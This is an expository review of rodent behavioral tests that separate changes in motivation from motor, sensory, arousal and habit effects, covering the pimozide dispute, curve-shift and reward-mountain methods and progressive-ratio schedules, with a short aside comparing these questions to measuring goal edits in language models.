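# Behavioral tests that separate changed motivation from changed movement or habit

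## What may have changed when an animal works less for a reward

Behavioral neuroscientists often judge how much an animal wants a reward by how much work it will do to get it. They usually put a rat or mouse in a small chamber and count how often it presses a lever for food. If a drug, brain lesion or genetic change lowers that count, the animal may want the food less, enjoy it less, find it harder to move, or be pressing out of habit. Since the 1970s, researchers have developed behavioral tests to tell these possibilities apart.

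A hungry rat has learned to press a lever for food pellets, earning one pellet for every five presses. In a half-hour session it makes 900 presses and earns 180 pellets. The next day an experimenter gives it a new drug before the session, and it makes 450 presses. Any of several changes could produce this drop. The drug may have weakened the rat's motivation to get food or made the pellets less pleasant to eat. It may have slowed the rat's forelegs or dulled its sight or touch. It may have changed the rat's arousal, leaving it drowsy or too restless to stay at the lever. The rat may no longer know what the lever does, or it may have shifted to pressing from habit, without using that knowledge.

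### What the rat has learned

The press is an instrumental response, an action the animal performs because it has produced an outcome, in this case a pellet. Psychologists distinguish instrumental learning from Pavlovian learning, in which the animal learns that one event predicts another regardless of what the animal does. If a tone always comes just before food, the tone becomes a Pavlovian cue, and the rat starts going to the food tray when the tone sounds.

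In practice the two kinds of learning get mixed up, because a lever can be a cue as well as a tool. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) describes experiments in which food followed whenever a lever slid into the chamber. Some rats went to the food tray, while others went to the lever and sniffed, nibbled and bit it, as if trying to eat it. So a rat may touch a lever without knowing that pressing it produces food.

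A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that connects presses to pellets. On a ratio schedule, each pellet requires some number of presses. The rat in the example is on fixed ratio 5, or FR5. On a variable ratio, the number varies around an average from pellet to pellet. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available only after some time has passed, and the first press after that collects it. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, liken a ratio schedule to foraging from a source that never runs out, and an interval schedule to taking nectar, which needs time to build up again.

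The reward schedule affects how much food a rat loses when it presses less. Let B be the rate of pressing and Y the rate at which rewards arrive. On a ratio schedule, Y = nB, where n is the chance that any one press produces a reward (here 1/5). For interval schedules, a widely accepted formula is Y = B/(tB + a), where t is the programmed interval and a is a constant that depends on the conditions of the experiment. When the FR5 rat slows from 30 presses a minute to 15, it gets 3 pellets a minute instead of 6. On an interval schedule averaging one minute, with a set at 1 for illustration, the same slowdown reduces its pellets only from about 58 an hour to about 56. The drugged rat on the ratio schedule therefore eats half as much during the session and stays hungrier, which may partly hide a loss of motivation.

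In extinction, the lever stays in place but the pellets stop, and the rat presses less and less. Researchers also use a session without pellets, called an extinction test, to count responses. Because no pellets arrive, the rat cannot learn anything new about what they are worth, so its pressing must depend on what it already knew.

Such tests help to separate two ways of controlling the same movement. On Perez and Dickinson's account, a goal-directed action depends on both a desire for pellets and a belief that pressing the lever produces them. If the animal loses either, the action should weaken. In a habit, a stimulus such as the sight of the lever triggers the response regardless of the pellet's current value. This definition is partly negative, which makes habits awkward to demonstrate. Turner and Balleine (2023) point out in *Stimulus control of habits* that researchers have established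 ways to confirm goal-directed control but no comparable positive criterion for habit.

### Direction and vigor

Salamone and Correa (2024), in *The Neurobiology of Activational Aspects of Motivation*, distinguish a directional side of motivation, which concerns what the animal seeks or avoids, from an activational side, which concerns how fast, how hard and how persistently it acts. The rat on the drug might have lost interest in food as a goal, or it might still head for food that is close and easy to get but no longer keep up the pressing that pellets require. Both are losses of motivation, so the term "reduced motivation" alone does not specify which one occurred.

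The activational side of motivation is also hard to separate from movement. Food restriction makes rodents run faster in a maze, and Salamone and Correa think it is unclear whether this reflects motor control, motivation or an overlap between the two. The tests can still distinguish a rat with numb paws from one that has just eaten. It is harder to use them to classify a treatment that makes effort less acceptable to the animal, because there may then be no clear line between being unable to work and being unwilling to.

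Much of the research concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger that midbrain neurons release into the nucleus accumbens. This region, low in the forebrain, links information about motivation and emotion to the circuits that control movement. Salamone and Correa argue that dopamine there mainly supports activation and effort, whereas Walton and Bouret (2019), in *What Is the Relationship between Dopamine and Effort?*, argue that it primarily encodes future reward and is less sensitive to how much effort the animal expects to make.

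### How each explanation produces the same fall

Weaker motivation is usually the explanation of interest. A rat that cares less about pellets, or is less willing to press five times for one, will press less. Reduced pleasure is another possibility. Berridge and colleagues distinguish the pull of a reward ("wanting") from the immediate positive reaction to consuming it ("liking"), and one can change without the other. But a rat that enjoys each pellet less also has less reason to earn the next one.

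Impaired movement lowers the number of lever presses even if the rat wants and enjoys the pellets as much as ever. In *Validation of operant social motivation paradigms*, lurcher mice, mutants with obviously poor coordination, pressed less than their normal siblings, and each press lasted much longer. The longer presses suggested that pressing took the mutants far more effort, which probably explained why they pressed less. A loss of sensation could also reduce pressing by making the lever hard to find or feel.

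An experimenter cannot assume a motor cause just because a treatment affects a brain system involved in movement. *What can rodent models tell us about apathy and associated neuropsychiatric symptoms* describes rats with partial damage to the dopamine neurons that supply the dorsal striatum, a region closely tied to movement. The rats responded much less for sucrose, but they kept their balance on a rotating rod as well as before, walked normally on an automated gait test, and could still press a lever at short intervals.

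Too little or too much arousal can lower the response count. A sedated rat spends part of the session doing nothing, while an overstimulated one may spend it pacing. This explanation also overlaps with hunger, which is itself arousing. Salamone and Correa note that small pellets delivered on a fixed schedule can make a food-restricted rat about as active as a dose of amphetamine does.

A rat that no longer knows what the lever does may be as hungry as ever and eat any pellet it finds, but it has no particular reason to press. Experimenters often add a second, inactive lever to detect this, though the results are not always easy to interpret. In *Dissociable dopaminergic and pavlovian influences in goal-trackers and sign-trackers*, rats on quinpirole, a drug that stimulates some dopamine receptors, pressed both levers less and about equally. They favored the active lever again once the treatment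 ended. A general slowing would explain the drop on both levers, but would not by itself erase the preference between them. The rats could have lost that preference because they temporarily lost track of which lever earned the reward, or because they knew but did not care.

A shift to habit is the least obvious candidate, since people think of habits as persistent. But it could lower the response rate if, as Perez and Dickinson's theory holds, the goal-directed and habit systems work at the same time and their outputs add together. If each system supplied half of the example rat's 30 presses a minute, a drug that disabled only the goal-directed system would leave 15 habitual presses. Balleine's *Corticostriatal Intrusions* instead reviews evidence that the two systems compete. Inactivating the dorsomedial striatum, a region that goal-directed action needs, immediately puts an action under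 habit control. If the systems only competed, habit might take over lever pressing with no drop in rate. Balleine also notes that performing a habit depends on general arousal or drive, so a sedative could weaken habitual pressing too.

### The logic common to the tests

One problem is that the total count doesn't show how the presses were spaced. In *Bouts, Pauses, and Units of Operant Performance*, Falligant, Hagopian and Newland (2024) point out that animals tend to respond in runs with pauses between them, and imagine two drugs that reduce pressing in different ways. To illustrate with the example rat, suppose that without a drug it makes its five presses at one per second, then takes five seconds to eat and start again. Drug A triples the pause, while drug B triples the time each press takes. Both drugs halve the number of presses the rat makes per minute, so the total count can't distinguish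 them.

| | Time per press | Pause between runs | Pellets in 30 minutes | Presses in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 1 second | 5 seconds | 180 | 900 |
| Drug A | 1 second | 15 seconds | 90 | 450 |
| Drug B | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 90 | 450 |

Falligant and colleagues would read Drug A as acting on motivation, because the rat takes longer to start a run of presses, and Drug B as acting on movement, because the rat presses more slowly within a run. They cite good evidence for this distinction. Mice exposed to methylmercury, a pollutant that damages sensation and movement, pressed more slowly within runs but started new runs as often as before. In rats, a day without food shortened the pauses between runs. But the distinction does not always hold. When one group raised the lever and made it stiffer, rats took longer to start a run but pressed no more slowly within it, so a purely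 physical change affected the measure that is supposed to reflect motivation.

Tests for changed motivation keep the movement constant, vary one other factor, and look for a pattern of results that only one of the explanations predicts. The experimenter keeps the lever, its height and the force it needs the same, but might change the number of presses per pellet, the value of the pellet, or the presence of a cue that predicts food. They then compare treated and untreated animals at each setting. If weak forelegs were the only problem, for instance, treated animals would press less to begin with, but making the pellets worthless should still reduce their pressing in the usual way.

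In a 1999 experiment, Aberman and Salamone reduced rats' lever pressing either by depleting dopamine in the nucleus accumbens or by feeding the rats beforehand, which makes food worth less to them. The two treatments could have looked alike at a single work requirement, so the experimenters tested four: 1, 4, 16 and 64 presses per pellet. Dopamine depletion had very little effect at one press per pellet, but its effect grew as more presses were required. Prefeeding reduced pressing much more than dopamine depletion did at one press per pellet, and less at 64. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that dopamine depletion simply takes away the appetite for food.

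That result has other possible explanations. For example, sixty-four presses take longer than one, so the rats might have been reacting to the delay. Later experiments, which Salamone and Correa also review, used interval schedules to show that the number of presses mattered beyond the time involved. Dopamine depletion had little effect when rats had to wait an average of 30, 60 or 120 seconds and then press once, but it had a substantial effect when the experimenters added a requirement of five or ten presses.

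A subtle motor problem could also go unnoticed when a reward requires one press and become serious when it requires 64, and varying the requirement cannot rule that out on its own. *Mobilization of endocannabinoids by midbrain dopamine neurons* describes mice that had an enzyme removed from their dopamine neurons. The mice pressed normally when each press earned a pellet, but fell behind when the number of presses required kept rising. Their normal performance at one press per pellet made a gross motor or learning deficit unlikely, but the experimenters also examined how the presses clustered into bursts, as a separate check on movement.

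The same question comes up when researchers attempt a goal edit on an AI system, meaning a change to its weights or internal activity that is supposed to change what it pursues. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) moved a language model's probability of choosing a given task from about 0.01 to about 0.99 by adding or subtracting a "preference vector" in its internal activity, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. But a changed choice need not mean a changed goal. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) edited models in a related way to make them give a target answer. When the answer labels swapped meanings, the unedited models adapted, but the effect of the edit did not reverse to match.

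## Rule out motor, sensory and arousal effects first

In the opening example, a drug cut a rat's lever presses from 900 to 450. Before asking whether the rat has lost interest in food, an experimenter should check that it can still move, eat, recognize the signals in the task and stay awake. Each check rules out only some explanations for the drop.

### The basic controls

To check locomotion, the experimenter can put the rat in an empty chamber crossed by light beams and count how often it breaks them. If a dose that halves lever pressing leaves this count unchanged, the drug probably has not sedated or crippled the rat. But walking takes less precision than pressing a lever, so the rat's forepaws may still be impaired. A lower count is harder to interpret because rodents forage mainly by moving around, as Salamone and Correa point out, so a less motivated rat may also walk less.

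Sleepiness can also look like a loss of motivation. In *Dopamine and Reward* (2008), Roy Wise describes rats that stopped working for rewarding brain stimulation after a drug prevented them from making noradrenaline, a chemical messenger involved in arousal. When the experimenter woke them, they went back to work until they fell asleep again.

In a free-consumption test, the experimenter gives the rat a dish of pellets and weighs what it eats. A rat that eats its usual amount still has an appetite and can chew and swallow, though it may be unwilling to work for food. A rat that eats little may still be able to eat. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, describe rats that starve beside available food after extensive destruction of their dopamine neurons, even though they can still walk, chew and swallow under some conditions. A single test can also miss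 a drug's effect. Wise reports that rats on dopamine blockers ate free food normally at first and cut back only when the test was repeated.

A discrimination test checks whether a treated rat still perceives and remembers the signals in the task. Pressing a lever might, for example, produce food only while a light is on. If the rat presses less overall but still presses mostly while the light is on, it can see the light and knows that it signals food. Animals can choose accurately even when they are barely active. Mice that cannot make dopamine hardly move unless something rouses them, but according to Wise, they could learn which arm of a T-shaped maze held food after being given caffeine. A poor score is ambiguous because the animal may see badly, remember badly or not care about the food.

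The experimenter can also train a second response that earns the same reward through different movements, such as running down an alley. If the drug reduces both pressing and running, a problem confined to the forepaws is unlikely, but general weakness or sedation could still explain the result. In one experiment that Wise cites, rats on a dopamine blocker stopped making a learned response for brain stimulation, then started a different one at normal strength before stopping that too. Exhaustion would not explain why the second response began at normal strength.

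Changing the reward can help rule out a motor effect. Rats pressing a lever for amphetamine injections pressed more after moderate doses of dopamine blockers, as they also do when each injection contains less amphetamine. A drug that only weakened their movements should not have increased pressing.

The timing of the drop within a session is another clue. If a drug impairs movement, the rat should press slowly from the first minute, but if it makes the reward worth less, the rat should start at its usual rate and slow down after trying the reward. Wise describes both patterns in rats working for brain stimulation. With pimozide, an antipsychotic that blocks dopamine receptors, the rats pressed normally for the first few minutes and then slowed or stopped. With phenoxybenzamine, which blocks noradrenaline receptors, they pressed slowly from the start and got no slower.

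In a related test, rats on a dopamine blocker ran down a two-meter alley to a lever that delivered the stimulation. Over ten trials, they pressed at normal rates for the first six, ran normally for the first seven and left the start box promptly for the first eight. Their pressing declined before their running, as one would expect if the stimulation had become less rewarding.

A decline within a session can have other causes, such as a full stomach. Wise, Spindler and Legault (1978), in *Major attenuation of food reward with performance-sparing doses of pimozide*, trained 48 rats to press for either food or saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. Undrugged rats slowed down during sessions with food but not with saccharin. Using saccharin therefore rules out fullness, but drugged rats might still slow down because they are tired or have a movement problem that worsens as they press.

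### The pimozide dispute

Wise and three other colleagues made the time-course argument about food in a 1978 paper in *Science*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets, then ran four 45-minute test sessions with two days of ordinary training between them. One set of rats received pimozide before each test and earned food as usual. In the first test, they pressed as much as normal at 0.5 mg/kg and almost as much at 1.0 mg/kg. In each later test, they started normally but stopped pressing sooner. Undrugged rats that received no food during the tests showed a similar decline, pressing about 200, 100, 50 and 25 times in the four tests.

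The rats' pressing for food might have declined because pimozide built up in their bodies. To test this, the experimenters gave another group its first three doses in the home cage and let these rats press for food only after the fourth. They pressed as avidly as rats on their first dose, so repeated doses alone had not caused the decline. It also required the rats to have eaten food while on the drug. Wise's group concluded that pimozide made food less enjoyable and called the effect "anhedonia", meaning a loss of pleasure.

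When Wise published a fuller statement of this hypothesis in 1982, two thirds of the initial commentaries disputed it or proposed an alternative. The main objection was that dopamine blockers impair movement or some other part of performance. Such an impairment would explain a low response count, but not why the rats started each session normally or why the home-cage group was unaffected.

Mason, Beninger and colleagues (1980), in *Pimozide-Induced Suppression of Responding*, had already raised a different objection, that two treatments can produce similar declines for different reasons. They reasoned that if pimozide worked by removing the reward, it should make no difference in a session that already had no reward. But in tests with groups of ten rats, those given pimozide and no food stopped pressing sooner than those given either treatment alone.

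This result is evidence that pimozide and extinction are not equivalent. But the drug could have both reduced the value of food and impaired performance, so the result does not show that pimozide left the reward intact. Wise later took roughly this position, writing that nobody had disputed the additional performance deficit.

Mason and colleagues also switched rats from one condition to the other. Some rats, whose pressing had fallen over three sessions without food, received food again in the fourth session, together with pimozide. If pimozide removed the reward, their pressing should have kept falling, but they pressed much more. Rats that switched from pimozide with food to extinction without the drug also pressed more. This second result is weaker evidence, because these rats were no longer drugged and had always found food worthwhile when undrugged.

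The rats did better still on a schedule that rewarded slow pressing, in which a press earned a pellet only if at least 15 seconds had passed since the last one. On 1.0 mg/kg of pimozide, rats that still earned food kept up their rate over three sessions, making about 25 presses every five minutes in the third. By then, undrugged rats whose presses no longer earned food had fallen to about 12. When these rats could earn food again, now on pimozide, their rate rose to about 24. The drugged rats also spaced their presses much as before, so they had not lost their sense of timing.

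Food probably could not have kept the rats pressing at this rate if pimozide had abolished its reward value. But a rat that has trouble starting movements might cope well with a schedule that requires only a few of them. The result fits a performance problem better than a complete loss of reward, though it does not rule out a partial loss.

Rats run for longer in extinction if the food was sometimes missing during training, because they have learned not to expect it every time. If a dopamine blocker cancels the reward, giving the drug on some training days should also make rats run for longer. Mason and colleagues tested this by giving rats pimozide before half of 20 daily trials in an alley. In extinction, those rats slowed down as quickly as rats that had always found food.

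Ettenberg and Camp got the opposite result in 1986 with haloperidol, another dopamine blocker. Wise recounts that they gave it to rats on 10 of 30 training days, then tested them without the drug or any reward. These rats ran as persistently as rats that had found the goal box empty on 10 days. The two experiments differed in the drug, the amount of training and the number of extinction trials per day, so it is unclear why the results disagree. Still, Ettenberg and Camp's result is hard to attribute to impaired movement, because the rats were off the drug when tested and ran better than rats that had always been rewarded.

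McFarland and Ettenberg later found an effect of haloperidol on running that appeared after the drug had worn off. Rats ran normally for food or heroin on the day they received the drug, but were reluctant to run the next day. Wise takes this to mean that they remembered a poorer reward. They might also have remembered feeling unwell in the goal box, which would make them reluctant even if they had enjoyed the food.

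Other results count against a purely hedonic account. In *Some effects of pimozide on nondeprived rats licking sucrose solutions*, Gramling, Fowler and Collins replaced lever pressing with licking, which requires very little work. For eight days, they gave some rats sucrose with pimozide and others no sucrose (extinction). The drugged rats' licking differed in both rate and pattern from that of the rats in extinction. Berridge and Robinson removed up to 99% of the dopamine from rats' nucleus accumbens and neostriatum, and the rats still reacted normally to sweet and bitter tastes.

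Berridge and Robinson report that Wise had retracted the claim that blocking dopamine reduces pleasure. In his 2008 review, Wise says the hypothesis was mainly about a reward's power to sustain behavior, which is usually accompanied by pleasure. He also dismisses the alternative that dopamine blockers reduce willingness to exert effort as "merely semantic", because he thinks that willingness is what people mean by motivation. But the distinction has practical consequences, because dopamine depletion and prefeeding affected lever pressing differently as the work requirement rose in Aberman and Salamone's experiment.

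Most affective neuroscientists have moved away from the idea that dopamine causes pleasure, according to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, but human evidence has kept the question open. In a placebo-controlled trial, *Striatal dopamine D2/D3 receptor regulation of human reward processing and behaviour*, Wall, Selvaggi and colleagues (2025) blocked one family of dopamine receptors in healthy volunteers for seven days. This impaired both motivated behavior and the experience of pleasure. A week of blockade may have effects that a single dose does not, so this finding does not directly contradict the results in rats.

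### Curve shifts in brain-stimulation reward

The pimozide experiments with food mostly compared treatments at one size of reward. Brain stimulation makes it easier to test many sizes. Rats will work for short trains of electrical pulses to the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibers that passes through the hypothalamus. The experimenter can set the strength of the reward precisely by changing the number of pulses per second, and rats do not get full as they do with food.

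In the curve-shift method, the experimenter plots how fast the rat presses at each of several pulse frequencies. The curve is usually S-shaped: the rat hardly presses for weak stimulation, presses faster as it gets stronger, and then reaches a maximum rate. If a drug moves the curve to the right, the rat needs stronger stimulation to keep up the same rate, which suggests that the reward has lost some of its effect. If the drug lowers the maximum, the rat presses more slowly than before even for the strongest stimulation, which suggests a problem with performance.

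In an invented example, Drug C doubles the frequency needed for any given rate of pressing, while Drug D halves the rate at every frequency.

| Pulses per second | No drug (presses per minute) | Drug C | Drug D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 50 | 30 | 4 | 15 |
| 100 | 56 | 30 | 28 |
| 200 | 60 | 56 | 30 |
| 400 | 60 | 60 | 30 |

At 100 pulses per second, both drugs cut pressing roughly in half, so testing only that frequency would not distinguish them. The full curves show that Drug C moves the half-maximum point from 50 to 100 pulses per second and leaves the maximum at 60 presses per minute, while Drug D leaves the half-maximum point at 50 but lowers the maximum to 30. The half-maximum point should be based on each curve's own maximum. With a fixed criterion of 30 presses per minute, Drug D would appear to move the curve far to the right, because the rat reaches that rate only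 with very strong stimulation.

Wise cites curve-shift experiments as evidence that moderate doses of dopamine blockers affect reward. In these experiments, rats needed more stimulation to reach their maximum pressing rate, but that rate did not fall. Higher doses are less selective, and a growing proportion of rats stopped working altogether at 0.4 mg/kg of pimozide and above.

Researchers have tried a similar approach with ordinary rewards by fitting a curve that relates response rate to how often rewards arrive. In a thesis also titled *Dopamine and reward*, Phillips found that low doses of dopamine blockers appeared to make rewards less effective, and higher doses appeared to impair movement as well. But the fitted curves were prone to artifacts, particularly when rewards were scarce, and Phillips concluded that this compromised the method.

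### Why a change in effort can look like a change in reward

A more basic problem is that a change in how much effort the reward seems to require can also shift the curve sideways. Hernandez, Breton and colleagues (2010), in *At What Stage of Neural Processing Does Cocaine Act to Boost Pursuit*, illustrate this with a lever that has a heavy counterweight. A drug could make a rat press it more for moderate stimulation either by strengthening the reward or by making the lever feel lighter. With very strong stimulation, the rat would press at its maximum rate even without the drug. Either effect would therefore move the middle of the curve and leave the top where it was.

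Peter Shizgal's laboratory at Concordia University in Montreal addressed this by varying how long a rat must work for the reward as well as the reward's strength. The rat has to hold down a lever for a set total time, called the price, to earn one train of pulses. The experimenter changes the pulse frequency and the price from trial to trial and records the share of the available time that the rat spends holding the lever. Plotted against both variables, this share forms a surface that the laboratory calls the "reward mountain". The surface is high where stimulation is strong and the price is low, and it slopes down as stimulation weakens or the price rises.

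The model behind the surface has two steps. In the first, the intensity of the reward, R, grows with the pulse frequency, F, and then levels off. In the second, the rat weighs that intensity against the price, P, and against what else it could be doing, such as grooming or resting. In simplified form:

R = Fᵍ / (Fᵍ + Fhmᵍ)

T = Rᵃ / (Rᵃ + (P/Pe)ᵃ)

T is the share of time the rat spends working. Fhm is the frequency that produces half the maximum reward intensity. Pe is the price at which the rat spends half its time working for the strongest possible reward. The exponent g determines how steeply reward intensity grows with frequency, and the exponent a determines how sharply the rat responds to a change in payoff.

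Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Fhm is 50 pulses per second, Pe is 20 seconds, g is 4 and a is 3. The experimenter first keeps the price at 4 seconds and varies only the frequency, as in a curve-shift experiment. The rat spends half its time working when R equals P/Pe, or 0.2, which happens at about 35 pulses per second. If Drug E halves Pe to 10 seconds, perhaps by making the lever seem harder to hold down, R must reach 0.4, which takes about 45 pulses per second. If Drug F instead makes the brain less sensitive to the stimulation, raising Fhm from 50 to 64, the rat also needs about 45 pulses per second.

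| | Frequency for half the time, at a price of 4 seconds | Time spent on the strongest stimulation, at a price of 4 seconds | Price for half the time, with the strongest stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 35 pulses per second | 99% | 20 seconds |
| Drug E | 45 pulses per second | 94% | 10 seconds |
| Drug F | 45 pulses per second | 99% | 20 seconds |

When each reward requires 4 seconds of work, the drugs are almost indistinguishable, and an experimenter could easily miss the small drop in maximum working time under Drug E. The difference becomes obvious when the experimenter keeps the stimulation at its strongest and increases the work required for each reward. The rat on Drug E will work only half as long for each reward as before, while the rat on Drug F will work just as long as before.

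The experimenter varies the frequency in some sets of trials, the price in others and both in the rest, then fits the surface to all of them together. One of the model's main predictions is that changing the duration of the pulse train should move the surface along the frequency axis but not the price axis. Earlier work had supported this prediction, and *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model* (Breton, Mullett and colleagues, 2013) retested it. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* reports that the model also gave a similar surface when rats worked for light that directly stimulated their dopamine neurons.

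Hernandez and colleagues used the method to re-examine cocaine, which researchers had long thought made the brain's reward circuits more sensitive. All seven of their rats would work more for the stimulation on cocaine, typically two to four times as much. Shifts along the frequency axis were much smaller, and in three of the rats they were not statistically reliable. When only the frequency varied, cocaine moved the curve to the left, as in earlier studies, but largely because the rats were willing to work more.

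Pimozide had the opposite effect. In *A new view of the effect of dopamine receptor antagonism*, Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and Shizgal gave six rats 0.1 mg/kg. The drug reduced the work requirement that five of them would accept, with an average decrease of 1.25-fold, and did not reliably change the frequency they needed for a half-maximal reward. The maximum time the rats spent working changed reliably in only one of them, so a general slowness to start pressing was probably not responsible. Earlier curve-shift studies had mostly failed to detect an effect at such low doses, which makes sense because reward intensity grows steeply with frequency. In the invented example, halving the acceptable work requirement moved the frequency curve by only about 28%.

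These results make it unlikely that low doses of pimozide weaken the stimulation signal before the brain converts it into reward intensity. They leave at least three explanations for the lower price. Pimozide may scale down every reward by the same proportion, which Shizgal's group calls a change in gain. It may make holding the lever seem more effortful, or make grooming and resting more attractive. A reduction in gain is fairly close to what Wise proposed, and an increase in perceived effort is close to Salamone and Correa's view, so the mountain model does not distinguish between these two views.

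The method also takes about three months per rat and works only over a narrow range of doses. In pilot tests, rats stopped working or worked too little at pimozide doses of 0.25 mg/kg and above. The food experiments used 0.5 and 1.0 mg/kg, doses at which the drug may well have had additional effects. Hernandez and colleagues suggest applying the method to food by varying the sucrose concentration instead of the pulse frequency.

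Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues suggest varying the physical effort of holding the lever, rather than how long it must be held, to distinguish a weaker reward from a greater sense of effort. Simpler measures of willingness to work have the same ambiguity. Hernandez and colleagues warn that a breakpoint, the last work requirement an animal completes before it quits, can change for any of the reasons that move the reward mountain along either axis.

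## Measure how hard the animal will work with a progressive ratio

William Hodos introduced the progressive-ratio schedule in 1961 as a measure of reward strength. The experimenter first trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food, usually on a low fixed ratio. In the test session, the number of presses required goes up after every reward until the rat stops pressing. Hodos ended the session once a rat had gone 15 minutes without a press. The experimenter records the breakpoint, which is the last requirement the rat completed. One session produces a breakpoint, so this method is much quicker than the reward mountain.

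### One session

The requirement can rise by the same number of presses each time or by growing steps. A common exponential schedule, which Olarte-Sánchez, Valencia-Torres and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative analysis of performance on a progressive-ratio schedule*, used with rats, sets the requirement for the nth reward at

ratio = 5e^(0.2n) − 5

rounded to the nearest whole number. For the first reward, 5 × 1.221 − 5 is about 1.1, which rounds to 1. For the tenth, 5 × 7.389 − 5 is about 31.9, which rounds to 32.

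| Reward number (n) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses required | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 32 |
| Total presses so far | 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 22 | 34 | 49 | 69 | 94 | 126 |

The next requirements are 40, 50, 62, 77 and 95. Suppose a rat earns its 14th pellet with 77 presses, makes 41 of the next 95, and then does not press for five minutes, which ends the session. Its breakpoint is 77, and it has made 396 presses in total. The next day, after a drug, it earns its 12th pellet with 50 presses and stops 10 presses into the next requirement. Its breakpoint has fallen by 35%, its total presses by 43% and its pellets by only 14%, so the size of the drug's effect depends heavily on which measure the experimenter reports.

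### What moves the breakpoint

Hungrier animals generally reach higher breakpoints. Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues trained rats to press for drops of sucrose solution or corn oil, first keeping them at 80% of their normal weight and then letting them eat freely in their home cages. Breakpoints were higher when the rats were hungry, and the feeding condition accounted for about half of the variation within rats. In control sessions, the hungry rats reached an average of 163 presses for sucrose and 174 for corn oil. Giving three pellets per requirement instead of one also raises the breakpoint, and giving the animal free food for an hour beforehand lowers it.

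Drugs that act on dopamine can raise or lower how hard an animal will work. In *Motivational assessment of mice using the touchscreen operant testing system* (2015), mice poked a screen with their noses instead of pressing a lever. Amphetamine, which raises dopamine levels, increased their performance by 63%. Raclopride and sulpiride, which block some dopamine receptors, reduced it by 28% and 19%, respectively.

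### Choices that change the number

Experimenters set up the schedule in different ways. In *A Touchscreen Motivation Assessment Evaluated in Huntington's Disease Patients*, the requirement for mice rose by two responses at a time. *Long-Term Effects of Chronic Intermittent Ethanol Exposure in Adolescent and Adult Rats* used a steeper exponential series. In *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, the reward was cocaine. In *A Novel Strategy for Dissecting Goal-Directed Action and Arousal Components*, Bailey, Jensen and colleagues (2015) gave mice only three minutes to resume pressing.

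| Study | First requirements | Gap that counts as stopping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | 4, then 18% more each time | 3 minutes without a press | 2 hours |
| Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues | 1, 2, 4, 6, 9 | 5 minutes without a press | 40 minutes |
| *A Touchscreen Motivation Assessment Evaluated in Huntington's Disease Patients* | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 minutes without a response | 45 rewards |
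| *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* | 1, 3, 5, 8, 12 | 40 minutes without a press | 4 hours |
| *Long-Term Effects of Chronic Intermittent Ethanol Exposure in Adolescent and Adult Rats* | 5, 8, 11, 16, 23 | 1 hour without a pellet | 6 hours |

The step size alone can change the breakpoint severalfold. Rivera, Guerrero Leon and colleagues (2025), in *A Progressive Ratio Task with Costly Resets Reveals Adaptive Effort-Delay Trade-Offs*, raised the requirement by one press at a time, and their rats earned an average of 67 pellets. A rat that earns 67 pellets this way has made about 2,300 presses and has a breakpoint of 67. On the exponential schedule above, the same number of presses would earn 22 pellets and give a breakpoint of 402. Comparing breakpoints between schedules therefore makes little sense.

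A time limit puts a ceiling on the measured breakpoint. When Bailey and colleagues gave mice methamphetamine, the animals worked for the full two hours, so some might have gone further with more time. A limit on rewards also creates a ceiling, since with steps of two and a maximum of 45 rewards, no mouse can have a breakpoint above 89.

The stopping criterion matters because animals pause after each reward, and for longer as the requirement grows. A treated rat that rests for four minutes and then resumes has quit under a three-minute rule but not a five-minute rule. Cocaine may need a longer criterion than food because a dose can itself disrupt pressing for a while.

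A rat can stop working because it is full, before the work requirement becomes too high, a problem that would not arise in a similar test of an AI agent. Rivera's rats ate about 3 grams of pellets in an average session. The rat in the invented session, on the exponential schedule, would have eaten about 0.6 grams of the same pellets. Very large rewards can lower the breakpoint because the animal fills up sooner.

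Training also affects how long an animal persists. Late in the session it presses dozens or hundreds of times without a reward, as in extinction, so a history of missed rewards can make it persist longer. Treated and untreated animals therefore need the same training, and both need practice on the schedule before the experimenter gives a drug. Mice in the 2015 touchscreen study took up to seven sessions to perform consistently. In *A reinforcement learning model with choice traces for a progressive ratio schedule*, Ihara, Shikano and colleagues (2024) excluded the first two days of testing, after which breakpoints varied by less than 15% from day to day.

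Because the steps between possible breakpoints grow larger, a few persistent animals can dominate a group mean. On the exponential schedule, a rat can score 77 or 95 but nothing in between, and at the top of the range one more pellet can add more than 70 to the score. The mice that Ihara and colleagues tested had breakpoints from 20 to 402 but earned only 8 to 22 pellets. If one mouse scores 20 and another 402, their mean breakpoint is 211, but their mean of 15 pellets corresponds to a breakpoint of 95. In the study by Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues, the 12 rats working for sucrose had a mean breakpoint of 163 and a standard deviation of about 134, calculated from the reported standard error.

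One remedy is to analyze the number of rewards earned. On this schedule, that is almost the same as adding five to the breakpoint and taking the natural logarithm, because the formula makes that logarithm rise by 0.2 with each reward. Rank-based tests also work. If the time limit cut some sessions short, survival analysis is better because it can treat the breakpoints from those sessions as minimum values.

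### How other changes can look like motivation

A motor problem can lower the breakpoint by making each press harder, delaying the food, or using up the session time. The test's rules can make this worse. In *Early Alterations in Operant Performance and Prominent Huntingtin Aggregation*, a study of a rat model of Huntington's disease, the rats had to leave less than two seconds between presses, which a slow rat could fail to do however much it wanted the pellet.

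The duration of each press is a simple check for a motor deficit. In *Validation of operant social motivation paradigms*, an inbred strain called BTBR pressed less for a social reward than the widely used B6 strain, but each press lasted about as long, so a motor deficit was unlikely to explain the difference.

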